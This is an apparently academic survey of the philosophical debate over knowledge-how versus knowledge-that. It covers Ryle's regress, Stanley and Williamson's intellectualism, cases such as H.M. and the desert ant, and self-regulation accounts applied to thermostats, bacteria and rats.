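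In *Knowing How*, Cath (2019) distinguishes two claims in the view that most philosophers took from Ryle. The negative claim, anti-intellectualism, is that knowledge-how is not any kind of knowledge-that. The positive claim is that knowledge-how is some kind of ability or complex disposition. Someone could accept the negative claim and reject the positive one.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle imagined a strong chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil can recite them all but may still play stupidly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim when he needs it or doesn't see how to apply it. An intellectualist could reply that the pupil lacks a further fact, about which maxim fits which position. But the pupil would have to apply that fact too, and might do so just as stupidly.

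Ryle took a similar puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this but still cannot see that it follows, and further statements of the same kind don't help. Ryle concluded that to know a rule of inference is to be able to reason in accordance with it.

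Philosophers disagree about how to turn these examples into a formal argument. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rests on four premises:

- Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact, as intellectualists believe.
- To use one's knowledge of a fact, one must contemplate that fact.
- Contemplating a fact is itself something one does.

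Suppose a chess player moves her knight. If knowing how to do this consists in knowing a fact, and using that knowledge requires contemplating the fact, then she must contemplate the fact before she moves. But she must also know how to contemplate it, which requires contemplating another fact, and so on. She would have to complete infinitely many acts of contemplation before touching the piece. Since people do move knights, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected intellectualism, the premise that knowing how consists in knowing a fact.

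In 1975 the philosopher Carl Ginet rejected the premise about contemplation instead. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) quotes his example of leaving a room. He knows that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, and he uses this knowledge automatically, without putting it into words even in his mind. In a 2001 paper that revived intellectualism, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson had also argued that people need knowledge-how only for what they do intentionally. Ryle's clumsy man uses no knowledge of how to tumble when he trips. Likewise, a driver who brakes at a red light may think of the light without doing so intentionally, in which case she doesn't need to know how to think of it.

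These replies defeat the argument as it stands. A defender of Ryle could drop contemplation and require only that anyone who uses a fact must know how to use it, which the stupid chess player seems not to know. But Stanley points out that this requirement would also be a problem for Ryle, because if using a fact takes knowledge of how to use it, using knowledge-how may take further knowledge-how. Ryle would need a reason to apply the requirement to facts but not to knowledge-how.

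### Thinking of the right thing

The stupid chess player remains a problem for intellectualists because he knows the maxims but doesn't apply them when he should. Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, bases a new regress on this kind of failure. If every intelligent action required the agent first to call up the relevant knowledge, and calling it up well were itself an intelligent action, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

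Stanley had denied that calling up knowledge can be intelligent or stupid. He thought that it happens automatically, so it can only go well or badly. Weatherson answers that forgetting a friend's birthday is automatic and also stupid. In another example, Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, and parties that Jack attends usually go badly. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and says the party will go well. Weatherson thinks it was smart of her to consider Jack and would have been stupid to consider an alien invasion.

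An intellectualist might say that Suzy knows which considerations are relevant, and that this knowledge guides her without her having to recall it. Weatherson thinks this is coherent but false, because people often know what is relevant and fail to think of it. For example, Bob is working on a puzzle about rational numbers. He knows that it often helps to restate such puzzles in terms of pairs of whole numbers, and would say so if anyone asked. But nobody asks, the idea never occurs to him, and he doesn't solve the puzzle. Weatherson thinks Bob has the knowledge but lacks a skill.

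Weatherson argues that skills, being dispositions, do not start a regress of their own. If a string is disposed to sound middle C when struck, nothing else has to happen between the strike and the note. He agrees that knowledge is also a kind of disposition. But Bob uses his fact about rational numbers often enough to count as knowing it, even though he is not disposed to think of it at the moment he needs it.

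Intellectualists can answer the regress argument by distinguishing two ways a performance can manifest knowledge-how. The knowledge may guide the performance, or the performance may merely be evidence of the knowledge, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. The regress arises only if knowledge guides the performance at every step. If Suzy's thinking of Jack is only evidence that she knows how to judge parties, no further knowledge has to guide that thought.

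This answer stops the regress, but then Suzy's knowledge doesn't explain why she thought of Jack, and thinking of him was much of what she did well. *Problems with intellectualism* (2013) criticises Stanley's appeal to automatic mechanisms on similar grounds, arguing that it cannot yield an adequate intellectualist account of skilful action. Weatherson's conclusion is more limited. His argument concerns intellectual skill, and he is sympathetic to the idea that people who say "she knows how" are often reporting practical knowledge of a fact. The revived regress therefore leaves room for intellectualism about knowledge-how, provided intellectualists don't expect it to explain everything intelligent about what people do.

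### Knowing a way to do it

Stanley and Williamson's positive account starts from English grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one, for example that the station kiosk sells them. Linguists explain "knows when", "knows who" and "knows what to do" in the same way. "Mary knows how to make pasta" appears to have the same structure, so Stanley and Williamson concluded that it is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of how to make pasta.

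That question can mean how Mary ought to make pasta, how anyone ought to, how Mary could, or how anyone could. Stanley and Williamson had in mind how Mary herself could make it. She doesn't need to know every way, since one recipe is enough. This gives a first version of their account:

S knows how to φ if and only if, for some way w of φ-ing, S knows that w is a way for S to φ.

S does not have to be able to describe w. Stanley gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who can't explain how he fights left-handers but can act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw."

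Other languages complicate the argument from grammar. The French for "Marie knows how to swim" is "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb, *umet'*, that never introduces a question. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano, using the ordinary verb for "know", but doesn't know how in the sense of *umet'*. Some philosophers conclude that the English "knows how" is ambiguous between two states.

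Pavese offers another explanation in *Skill in Epistemology II*. The Russian sentence may mean that John knows how people play the piano but not how he himself could play it. English "knows how" has the same two readings, and the second reading could still describe knowledge of a fact. Pavese also notes that Italian speakers must include the word for "how" when they say that someone knows how to treat her colleagues, and this is surely knowledge-how too.

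Her explanation removes the apparent counterexample, but even she thinks the best case for intellectualism is not linguistic. Grammar may be good evidence of how speakers classify what people know, but it is weaker evidence that everything they classify together is the same sort of psychological state.

### The swimmer who would drown

Suppose a learner who cannot swim is watching a swimmer, and her instructor points and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The instructor is right and the learner believes her, so the learner now knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. The first version of Stanley and Williamson's account therefore implies that she knows how to swim, although she plainly still doesn't.

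Stanley later suggested that the answer depends on what "could" means. The learner knows how she could swim after training, but not how she could swim in her present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this with a case from the philosopher Ephraim Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, forgets how she swims, although her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown.

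In 2001 Stanley and Williamson proposed that a person who knows how to swim must grasp the fact under a practical mode of presentation. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something. Their example is John, who sees his own reflection with its trousers on fire but mistakes the mirror for a window. He believes "that man's trousers are on fire" but not "my trousers are on fire", although both thoughts are about the same man and trousers. Similarly, the learner and a competent swimmer may know the same fact about the same way of swimming, but only the swimmer thinks of it practically.

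It is hard to say what thinking practically is. If it just means thinking of a way of swimming as a person who knows how to swim would, the account is circular. Pavese has tried to make the idea precise with what she calls practical senses. She borrows the notion of a sense from the logician Gottlob Frege, for whom "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" pick out the same planet through different senses. Similarly, different computer programs can produce the same result through different steps.

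A practical sense resembles a program because it breaks a task into operations the system can already carry out and specifies how to combine them. A machine that can add but has no operation for multiplying can't follow the instruction "multiply 6 by 4", but it can follow "start at zero and add 6 four times", which specifies the same task. The learner at the pool has only the instruction "do what that swimmer is doing", which she can't follow, just as the machine can't follow the instruction to multiply. The swimmer represents the task through smaller instructions, all of which she can execute. Anyone who represents a task this way therefore has the ability to perform it.

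This account is much clearer than the phrase "practical mode of presentation" alone, but it doesn't explain the smallest operations. The machine adds without following further instructions for adding. If a swimmer knows how to make her most basic movements, that knowledge can't consist in having instructions built from simpler movements. If she can simply make them, her knowledge of how to swim rests partly on abilities that are not knowledge of facts, which is close to what Ryle believed. Other critics object that the representations the brain uses to control movement are too fine-grained to be parts of thoughts. Pavese has replied that a practical representation need not involve concepts, just as a person can see a shade of colour without having a concept of it.

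Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, doubts that practical thoughts, even if they exist, would support intellectualism. A person using a hammer can perhaps think of "this way of hammering" in a way that an onlooker cannot, but this may be only because she has already learned to hammer. Glick makes the same point about a pianist who plays an intricate passage and is later surprised by a written description of her finger movements. Intellectualists must hold that the practical thought is part of what knowing how consists in, but the examples fit equally well with its being a result of knowing how.

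He also asks what would make such a thought practical. It can't be the feeling of one's own limbs, because people who have lost that sense have learned to perform bodily actions without it. It can't be a memory of what the action feels like either, since a man who has not wiggled his ears for years might forget the feeling and still know how to do it. Pavese's executable instructions are a good answer to this part of the challenge. They don't settle whether the instructions or the know-how comes first, since a person might acquire the instructions by learning how to swim.

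### Where ability and knowledge-how come apart

Susie has the ability to annoy Joe but doesn't know how to annoy him. She thinks the smoke from her cigarettes bothers him, when he is actually annoyed by her tapping on the packet. John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright described a similar case in 2009. A novice skater is badly wrong about how to do a salchow, a figure-skating jump, but a neurological abnormality makes her perform the right movements whenever she tries. Intellectualists can easily explain both cases, because neither woman knows which way of acting brings her success. The cases refute the simple view that knowledge-how is just ability, but anti-intellectualists don't have to hold that view.

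A much-discussed case in the other direction concerns Pat, who has taught skiing for twenty years. His students have won international medals with stunts that he has never been able to do. When Bengson, Moffett and Wright presented the case to 190 people, 81 percent judged that Pat knows how to do the stunts but is unable to do them. Early intellectualists welcomed this verdict because it seems incompatible with explaining knowledge-how as ability.

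Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, argues that Stanley and Williamson's account can't accommodate it either. They require Pat to know of some way that it is a way for Pat himself to do the stunt. But he is a good instructor because he knows how his students could do it. It seems right to say that he knows how, though only in the sense that he knows how one does such stunts. The survey result doesn't count against this reading, since people could have understood "knows how" in that general sense.

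Barker also considers why Pat can't do the stunts. If his skis are broken, he still has the ability and lacks only the equipment. If he has severe arthritis, at best he knows a way he could do them if he didn't have arthritis. Once the story is filled in so that he clearly lacks the ability, it is hard to believe that he knows a way for himself to do the stunts. Barker concludes that both sides should accept that knowledge-how requires ability, as Pavese already does, and should argue instead about whether ability is ever enough. This is persuasive in Pat's case, and it makes the swimming case easier to explain, but it leaves intellectualists with one less reason to prefer their view to Ryle's.

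### The lucky light bulb

Philosophers generally agree that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge-that. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a true and reasonable belief about the time, but doesn't know the time. Cases like this are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two influential examples in 1963. If a person can know how to do something by this kind of luck, knowledge-how seems to differ from knowledge-that.

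Cath argues that a person can know how to do something without having the corresponding knowledge-that. In his example, Charlie has never seen the end of a light bulb or the inside of a fitting, so he looks up how to change a bulb in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. He finds accurate instructions and understands them perfectly. But the book's disgruntled author filled the rest of it with misleading instructions, so Charlie was very lucky to read some that were right. Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to change a bulb, although his belief about how to do it depends too much on luck to be knowledge-that.

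Stanley replies that luck is compatible with other kinds of knowing too. Suppose a teacher gives each child in a class a note naming a city, and only one note says "Vienna". It seems true that the child with that note knows the answer to "What is the capital of Austria?", although the child is right by luck.

This reply is risky for Stanley, since his linguistic argument assumes that knowing an answer means knowing a fact. If the child knows the answer without knowing that Vienna is the capital, that assumption is false. He could say that people speak loosely about the child, but then they may also be speaking loosely about Charlie. A 2019 experimental study by Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd gave mixed results, so the common reaction to Charlie is too uncertain to refute intellectualism.

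Cath has also proposed a compromise, in which knowledge-how is a special, practical kind of knowledge-that which is compatible with such luck. This keeps the claim that knowledge-how is knowledge of facts, but gives up one of the features philosophers usually use to recognise such knowledge.

### H.M. and the mirror

Some philosophers think that the study of amnesia has settled this question. A patient known as H.M. could not form new memories of facts or events after surgeons treated his severe epilepsy by removing the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue from both sides of his brain. In a study that the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1962, he practised tracing a five-pointed star while seeing it only in a mirror. He improved over ten trials, although he could not store new facts about the task from one trial to the next.

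Cognitive scientists explain such cases by distinguishing a declarative memory system, for facts and events, from a procedural one, for skills. If knowledge of how to move is entirely in the procedural system and all knowledge-that is in the declarative one, then some knowledge-how requires no knowledge-that.

Pavese replies, as do Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, that H.M. could not begin a trial until someone told him what the task was. He therefore needed declarative knowledge to trace the star on purpose. This is a good reason to deny that his knowledge-how was entirely procedural. But the instructions can't explain why he got better, since he needed them before every trial.

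Critics of intellectualism have accordingly weakened their claim and now argue only that knowledge-how includes more than declarative knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer appear to accept this. Cath suggests that what H.M. gained may have been a precondition of knowledge-how rather than part of it, as a working arm might be. Pavese counts it as part of H.M.'s knowledge-how but treats it as a practical representation that doesn't involve concepts. The experiment can't settle which view is right. It shows that practice changed something other than H.M.'s memory for facts, but the dispute is about whether what changed was part of his knowledge.

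### What acting on purpose requires

On a common view, acting intentionally requires knowledge-how, and intellectualists add that the agent must also know some fact about the means. Someone who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random does not defuse it intentionally, and the natural explanation is that she didn't know which wire to cut. If acting intentionally always involves both knowledge-how and knowledge of means, the simplest explanation may be that knowledge-how consists at least partly in knowledge of means.

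The bomb case is weak evidence for this, because the person cutting wires at random also lacks a dependable ability to defuse bombs. An anti-intellectualist can say that this is why her success was not intentional. Pavese's example of Miriam is harder to explain that way. Miriam has been blind from birth and has never heard of chess, but she has learned an algebraic version of its rules. After gaining her sight, she comes across a chessboard and works out two ways of matching the rules to the pieces. One gives chess, and the other gives a game in which the king and queen swap roles. She understands both sets of rules and could follow either, but she can't play chess intentionally until someone tells her which set is chess.

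Here she lacks a fact, and anti-intellectualists have to explain why she needs it. They can accept that some knowledge-how depends on knowing a fact, such as which game is chess, but deny that it consists entirely in knowing facts. Ryle's example of the stupid player, who knows which game is chess and much else, supports this view.

Simple actions are harder for intellectualists to explain. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes a man who has recovered from a paralysing injury but does not believe he has. He tries to clench his fist and succeeds. He seems to have clenched it intentionally without believing, and so without knowing, that he could. Intellectualists reply that he must have had some confidence that he would succeed, and that even partial confidence can amount to knowledge of a probability.

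Intellectualists also have to explain people who are wrong about what they do. Skilled ball players catch a ball partly by moving their eyes ahead of it, but they believe that they follow it the whole way. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines believing something as, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. By that standard, the players do believe that their way of moving their eyes is a way to catch the ball, whatever they say about it. But the more an intellectualist relies on such a definition, the less knowing a fact involves considering or stating it, and the closer it comes to the kind of disposition that Ryle contrasted with knowing facts.

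## Whether adaptive control counts as knowing how

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees more dependably than most people could by hand. Ryle thought that performing well was only part of knowing how, so on his view this dependability is not enough. But if knowledge-how is not knowledge of facts, it may seem that the thermostat lacks nothing it needs. Several philosophers have recently tried to say exactly what else knowing how requires.

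### The clock and the seal

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle observed that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either intelligent. In his phrase, being intelligent means "to regulate one's actions and not merely to be well-regulated". The clock and the seal meet standards, but an intelligent agent also applies standards to her own performance, and is ready to correct her mistakes, build on her successes and learn from other people's examples.

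Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, think that a misquotation has helped to keep later philosophers from seeing this contrast. Ryle goes on to say that people commonly express "this point" by saying that an intelligent agent thinks what he is doing. When Stanley quoted the remark in 2011, he replaced "this point" with "the intellectualist point" in brackets. This made Ryle seem to be describing the view he was attacking, when he was explaining his own.

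Ryle connected the contrast with learning. Saying that a bird is migrating does not imply that it has learned to fly south, just as saying that a sugar lump is dissolving does not imply that it has learned to dissolve. But a soldier who fixes his bayonet to defend himself must have learned some lessons and not forgotten them. Learning in this sense requires more than repetition. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. He should also be able to use them, for instance to work out how many toes there are in a room with six people.

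Ryle held that an intelligent performance need not include a "shadow-act" of contemplating rules. A tennis player uses her wits in playing, and for Ryle this is one activity rather than two. So, on his view, the soldier need not have an inner process that the bird lacks. According to *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* (Small, 2017), Ryle wanted to explain intelligent action by dispositions without making it merely mechanical or animal. If so, the soldier and the bird must differ in what they would do in other situations. This makes the question partly testable, since we can observe what an animal or a machine does when its usual response stops working.

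By that test, the seal is an awkward example. Trainers reward seals with fish, so a seal has to try various movements and repeat the ones that get rewarded. It may be well drilled now, but it learned its tricks through something like correcting its mistakes.

### Regulating oneself

Elzinga (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Knowledge How*, turns Ryle's contrast into a definition. Someone knows how to do something if and only if she can reliably meet the standards for doing it and does it responsibly. Turman (2021), in *Thinking What One is Doing*, explains that acting responsibly requires self-regulation, which means trying different approaches and responding to how they turn out. The agent must have gained her ability by regulating her earlier attempts and must be disposed to keep adjusting as conditions change.

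The requirement about the past excludes Hawley's imagined baker, who does not know how to bake a cake but has exactly the right ingredients around him and happens to be disposed to throw them together in the right way. He would reliably bake good cakes, but not because of anything he had learned. The requirement also excludes Susie, who annoys Joe by tapping on her cigarette packet, because she never adjusted her tapping to his reactions.

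The same requirement excludes people who seem to have knowledge-how. If someone woke from brain surgery able to play the piano and to correct her own playing, most of us would say she knew how to play, although she had never practised. In later work, Elzinga says the agent must regulate the ability now, but it doesn't matter how she acquired it. He describes self-regulation as a cycle of performing, responding to feedback and repeating until the performance meets the standard. He thinks rats and honeybees regulate their navigation in this way and so have knowledge-how, whether or not they know any facts.

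Taken literally, the cycle also describes *E. coli*. The cell swims, responds to whether the attractant is increasing, and repeats this until it is near the food. But Elzinga also says that the self-regulation he has in mind involves changing one's default response through learning. Methylation doesn't do this, because it alters the cell's response to a particular concentration but leaves the rule that relates methylation to activity the same. The cell therefore doesn't get better at climbing gradients with practice. An ordinary thermostat likewise corrects the temperature of the room without changing how it does so.

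Some thermostats record how long the house took to warm up and, if it warmed up late, start the boiler earlier the next morning. Such a device performs, responds to error and alters its default response, so on a literal reading of the definition it knows how to have the house warm by seven. Elzinga could reply that the deadline matters only to the owner, whereas a rat's success matters to the rat. But the definition mentions only the standards for an activity, not whether meeting them matters to the agent.

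Bäckström and Gustafsson would probably distrust any definition that, like Elzinga's, seems to add self-regulation to an ability. They read Ryle as rejecting every attempt to treat intelligence as an extra feature of behaviour that would otherwise lack it. Turman's revision makes self-regulation harder to separate from the ability. A competent baker checks her cake with a skewer, so she can cope with a deep pan or a high altitude. If she also needs coffee before she can concentrate, that is a condition for using her method, not part of it. On Turman's version, she knows how to bake if she can, under some conditions, follow a method that copes with such variations and responds to past results. Self-regulation is then a feature of how she bakes, and a baker who is often careless can still know how to bake.

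### Trial and error

An agent can meet Ryle's requirement through Thorndike's law of effect, without a second intelligent agent inside it to judge its mistakes. A process that produces varied responses and keeps the ones that work does not have to contain any intelligence. In a 1975 essay, Dennett argued that psychology could not do without this principle in some form, because an explanation of intelligence must not assume intelligence. Elzinga builds on this argument because he regards trial and adjustment as the core of self-regulation.

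Dennett later arranged the ways of generating and testing behaviour in what he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test:

- Darwinian creatures have behaviour that natural selection has fixed, so only the death or survival of individuals tests it.
- Skinnerian creatures try out responses during their own lives and repeat those that bring reward.
- Popperian creatures first try out possible actions on an inner model of the world, so a bad idea can fail there without harming them.
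- Gregorian creatures also use tools that others have made, especially language.

Dennett named the last three after Skinner, the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Each floor includes the ones below it, so a Skinnerian creature is also a product of natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, reports that the psychologists Russell Gray and Alex Taylor worried that a tower suggests a ladder of nature, whereas evolution produces branching trees. Godfrey-Smith finds the concern reasonable but replies that evolution can still involve steps that must come in a certain order. For the question of knowledge-how, it is safer to apply the floors to particular behaviours than to whole species, since one animal may be Skinnerian about food and only Darwinian about its reflexes.

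Elzinga uses an example of two organisms that eat berries to support the claim that knowledge-how requires self-regulation. Yellow berries, which used to be good to eat, become poisonous. One organism can learn to change its response, while the other keeps eating yellow berries however often they make it ill. Elzinga finds it intuitive that the second organism lacks knowledge-how.

The rule for model-free learning makes the difference between the organisms precise. Suppose V, the stored value of eating a yellow berry, is 1 in both organisms, and each bad berry counts as a reward of −1. In the first organism, α, which sets how far each outcome moves V, is 0.1, so V soon falls below zero and the organism turns to other food. In the second, α is zero, so V stays at 1. Before the berries turned bad, the two organisms behaved the same way and stored the same value.

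The first organism meets Elzinga's condition without representing its goal. V records how well eating yellow berries has gone, but no part of the organism stands for food or health as something to be reached. A goal representation guides behaviour by standing for an outcome that has not occurred yet. The reward signal does not do this, although it distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, because it arises only after an outcome has occurred. If Elzinga is right, trial and error can therefore produce knowledge-how in a creature that represents no goal.

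The example supports Elzinga's condition less firmly than it seems to. Once yellow berries are poisonous, the second organism no longer feeds itself well, so even someone who equates knowledge-how with ability can say that it doesn't know how to feed itself well. Elzinga must also claim that it lacked knowledge-how earlier, when it behaved as successfully as the first organism, and intuitions about that are much weaker.

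Self-regulation also comes in degrees. With α at 0.001, an organism would have to eat 693 bad berries before V fell below zero, and it is hard to say whether such an organism regulates itself. Elzinga accepts that the boundary may be somewhat vague.

### Guidance by understanding

Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, also develops Ryle's view but requires much more for knowing how. On his account, knowing how to do something is a competence, a reliable ability to do it well, guided by an understanding of what that takes. Understanding an activity means being able to assess performances of it, including one's own. A cook who understands sauces can tell that a sauce is too thin and that simmering would thicken it. Löwenstein argues that such assessments require concepts, and that correct ones are knowledge of facts. The cook doesn't have to make these assessments every time, so she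 can often work automatically.

Löwenstein therefore takes a position between the two sides. Ability, understanding and factual knowledge are each necessary for knowledge-how, but none is enough alone. On this view, a pocket calculator has the ability to calculate but does not know how to, even if it double-checks its results, because it does not understand calculation. A robot that learned from experience would know how to do things only if what it learned amounted to conceptual understanding, and Löwenstein leaves open whether it could.

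Löwenstein applies the same test to animals and infants. Earthworms have only abilities. Chimpanzees have concepts, factual knowledge and knowledge-how, and perhaps ravens and dolphins do too, though he describes these verdicts as intuitions. A human infant first acquires sophisticated abilities and then, perhaps gradually, acquires concepts, factual knowledge and knowledge-how together. He therefore disagrees with the common view that children know how to do things before they know any facts.

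The case of H.M. shows how Löwenstein's account differs from Elzinga's. H.M. got better at tracing a star in a mirror but needed new instructions each time. Löwenstein holds that the instructions let H.M. understand the task, so he knew how to do it during each trial. Once he forgot them, on this view, he kept only an improved ability. Elzinga's definition seems to imply that H.M. still knew how between trials, because he had improved by correcting his errors and could correct them again whenever someone explained the task.

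A 1996 study gives Löwenstein some support. He reports that patients with amnesia learned a new skill as quickly as other people but did much worse at applying its principles to a new task. Memory for facts seems to have mattered less for acquiring the skill than for using it flexibly, and flexibility is what Ryle thought the seal lacked. But the result concerns people, who normally use facts in this way, and doesn't show that a rat needs factual knowledge to adjust to a changed maze.

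Part of the disagreement is about words. Löwenstein is willing to speak of grades of knowledge-how, with "animal know-how" below the "reflective" kind, and says that the difference between this and his own usage is mainly terminological. With the graded vocabulary, he and Elzinga could agree about what rats can do, but they would still disagree about whether a person's knowledge-how always depends on concepts.

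### Dogs, ants and propositions

Intellectualism, the view that all knowledge-how is knowledge of facts, faces a related difficulty. It implies that any animal that knows how to do something knows a fact, which seems to require concepts. Noë, Jennifer Hornsby and others object that this over-intellectualizes knowledge-how. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) gives the example of his dog, Pip, who knows how to catch a Frisbee, but it is still an open question whether dogs can grasp propositions, which are what "that" clauses express.

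Stanley and Williamson reply that people ascribe factual knowledge to animals as readily as they ascribe know-how. People say, for example, that Pip knows he has to go into the kitchen when visitors come. Stanley and Williamson think that whatever explains this way of talking should also explain talk about Frisbees. Noë answers that he is asking about Pip, not about sentences. He is sure that Pip knows how to catch a Frisbee, and he believes that Pip does not grasp the proposition about visitors. Intellectualists can't accept both claims if knowing how to catch a Frisbee requires similar factual knowledge.

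Noë is right that the way people talk cannot settle what dogs know. But this also weakens his own premise that Pip has knowledge-how rather than a well-trained ability, since his confidence in it rests largely on how natural it is to say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that comparative psychologists routinely attribute concepts to many animals that lack language, so Pip may not be much of a problem for intellectualists.

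Insects are a harder case because there is less evidence that they have concepts. Michael Devitt gives the example of the desert ant, which seems to know how to get back to its nest, although it would be rash to credit it with beliefs about how to do so. An intellectualist can reply that similar behaviour doesn't have to come from the same kind of state. Unlike the ant, a hiker can give up her route on hearing that a bridge is down. This reply is reasonable, but if the intellectualist says that the ant has no knowledge-how, she stops using ordinary speech as a guide in this case, even though Stanley and Williamson's first argument for their view was based on ordinary speech.

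Devitt also appealed to the separation of declarative and procedural memory, as critics who cite H.M. do. In *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, Schwartz and Drayson examine Stanley's answer that procedural memory might contain its own propositions about ways to act. Declarative memory already has separate systems for personal episodes and general facts, so a further system need not mean a different kind of content. Schwartz and Drayson reply that this shows only that procedural memory could be propositional, and that psychologists would need a reason to think it is.

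Some of this dispute depends on what a proposition is. Stanley allows that it may be an unstructured function from possible worlds to truth values, which sorts possible situations into those where the proposition is true and those where it is false. An ant could then be related to a proposition without containing anything like a sentence, which makes insects less of a problem for intellectualism. But the same reasoning applies to a thermostat. In the analysis by Virgo and colleagues, an observer can ascribe to the thermostat the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and this belief also picks out a set of possible situations. Intellectualists who rely on unstructured propositions must therefore explain what more it takes to know one.

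### Reliable information as knowledge

One answer is that knowledge is reliable information of a suitable kind. Dretske proposed in 1981 that to know something is to have a belief caused by the relevant information. On his account, a signal carries the information that a door is open only if, given the signal, the door is certain to be open. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued that scientists who study animal behaviour already treat knowledge as a natural phenomenon. On his view, it consists of true beliefs that come from reliable processes and help to explain how animals succeed in their environments. Neither account requires an animal to reflect on its reasons.

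Other philosophers set a higher standard for knowledge. In a passage that Löwenstein quotes, Keith Lehrer compares small children and animals to telephones that store numbers. On his view, they have information but do not know it is correct, because they have no conception of the difference between correct information and misinformation. Ernest Sosa accepts both standards by distinguishing animal knowledge, which is roughly reliable true belief, from reflective knowledge, which includes some understanding of why one's belief is trustworthy.

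On the less demanding standard, the desert ant may know where its nest is. Its inner record usually matches the nest's direction and distance, comes from a reliable process and guides the ant home. Dretske and Kornblith also require a belief, and it is less clear that the record is one, since the ant may be able to use it only for walking home and searching. Elzinga suggests that such map-like states might count as a kind of knowledge that doesn't involve propositions.

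On Stanley and Williamson's intellectualist account, someone who knows how to get home knows, of some way of getting there, that it is a way for her to do so. Even if the ant knows where its nest is, that knowledge does not meet this condition. Its record gives the nest's position but does not represent walking in that direction as a means of reaching the nest, and the ant may simply be built to walk the distance. A rat that passes a devaluation test has a stronger claim to know how, because it has stored a connection between an action and its result. If it knows that pressing the lever brings food, it knows a way to get food.

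### Knowing-that as a kind of knowing-how

Noë suggests that intellectualists may have the relation backwards, and that all knowledge of facts depends on a more basic knowledge-how. Piccinini and Hetherington defend a detailed version of this idea in *Knowing That as Knowing How*. On their view, to know that it is raining is to know how to represent the rain, ground the representation in the fact that it is raining, use that representation to guide action and store traces of it. They also count exercising this know-how as part of the knowledge.

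They base the account on structural representation. A nervous system represents its surroundings in this sense when it has a system of internal states that

- correspond to features of the surroundings in a way that preserves their relations,
- carry information about those features,
- become active in response to signals from them,
- can sometimes remain active without them, and
- can guide action because of all this.

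The ant's record of distance appears to meet these conditions. Longer distances correspond to larger totals, the ant's strides change the total, and the total still guides the ant after a displacement, when it no longer matches the actual distance. This account also requires less than Dretske's for a state to carry information, since the state only has to make a fact more probable. Piccinini and Hetherington think that most animals have implicit knowledge of basic facts, and that language adds the ability to make it explicit.

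An online discussion of *Practicising to know*, a paper that relates this kind of view to Confucian philosophy, includes an objection to the slogan "knowing that is a kind of knowing how". Even if parents in some society were a kind of bill payer, parenting would not be a kind of paying, because people parent children and pay bills. Similarly, people know propositions, but they know how to perform activities. The objection shows that the slogan is careless, but it is less damaging to the underlying claim that someone counts as knowing a fact because of what she knows how to do with representations of it.

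Piccinini and Hetherington also say that neural computation is a kind of knowing how. Elzinga's condition makes this harder to accept. A nervous system that learns to correct its representations might qualify, but a fixed circuit that represents distance accurately and never improves would not, like Ryle's clock. But if Piccinini and Hetherington are right, intellectualists cannot use an animal's factual knowledge to explain its knowledge-how, because the factual knowledge would already consist of knowledge-how.

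### Five systems and four accounts

On the simplest ability view, knowing how to do something is just being able to do it reliably. Nobody in the debate now seems to defend this bare version, but it is useful for comparison. The four accounts have the following implications for the thermostat, the bacterium, the two kinds of rat and the desert ant.

| System and task | Intellectualism | Simple ability view | Elzinga | Löwenstein |
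|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: keeping a room at the set point | No. It knows no fact about how to heat a room. | Yes. It does so dependably. | No. It corrects the temperature but never its way of responding. | No. It cannot assess what it does. |
| *E. coli*: reaching food | No. Its internal state reflects recent changes in concentration, not a way of reaching food. | Yes, over many runs. | No. Methylation adapts the cell but leaves its rule unchanged. | No. It has no concepts. |
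| Overtrained rat: getting food with a lever | Probably, if rats can know facts, though its pressing does not use the fact. | Yes. | To some extent. It learned by trial and error but now responds to only some errors. | Probably not, unless rats have concepts. |
| Devaluation-sensitive rat: getting food with a lever | Yes, if rats can know facts. It has stored that pressing brings food. | Yes. | Yes. It learned by trial and error and still adjusts. | Doubtful. It would need to understand the task, not just store a connection. |
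| Desert ant: getting home | Doubtful. Information about where the nest is may not be knowledge of a way to reach it. | Yes. | Yes for routes it has learned, doubtful for path integration. | Probably not. It shows little sign of concepts. |

Someone who equates knowledge-how with ability could still reject the first two verdicts in that column by counting only abilities to perform actions. Noë, who thinks of knowledge-how as ability, points out that Hannah does not know how to digest food, because digestion is a process inside her and not something she does. A thermostat's switching may not be an action either. A bacterium's swimming is harder to dismiss, since the whole cell swims.

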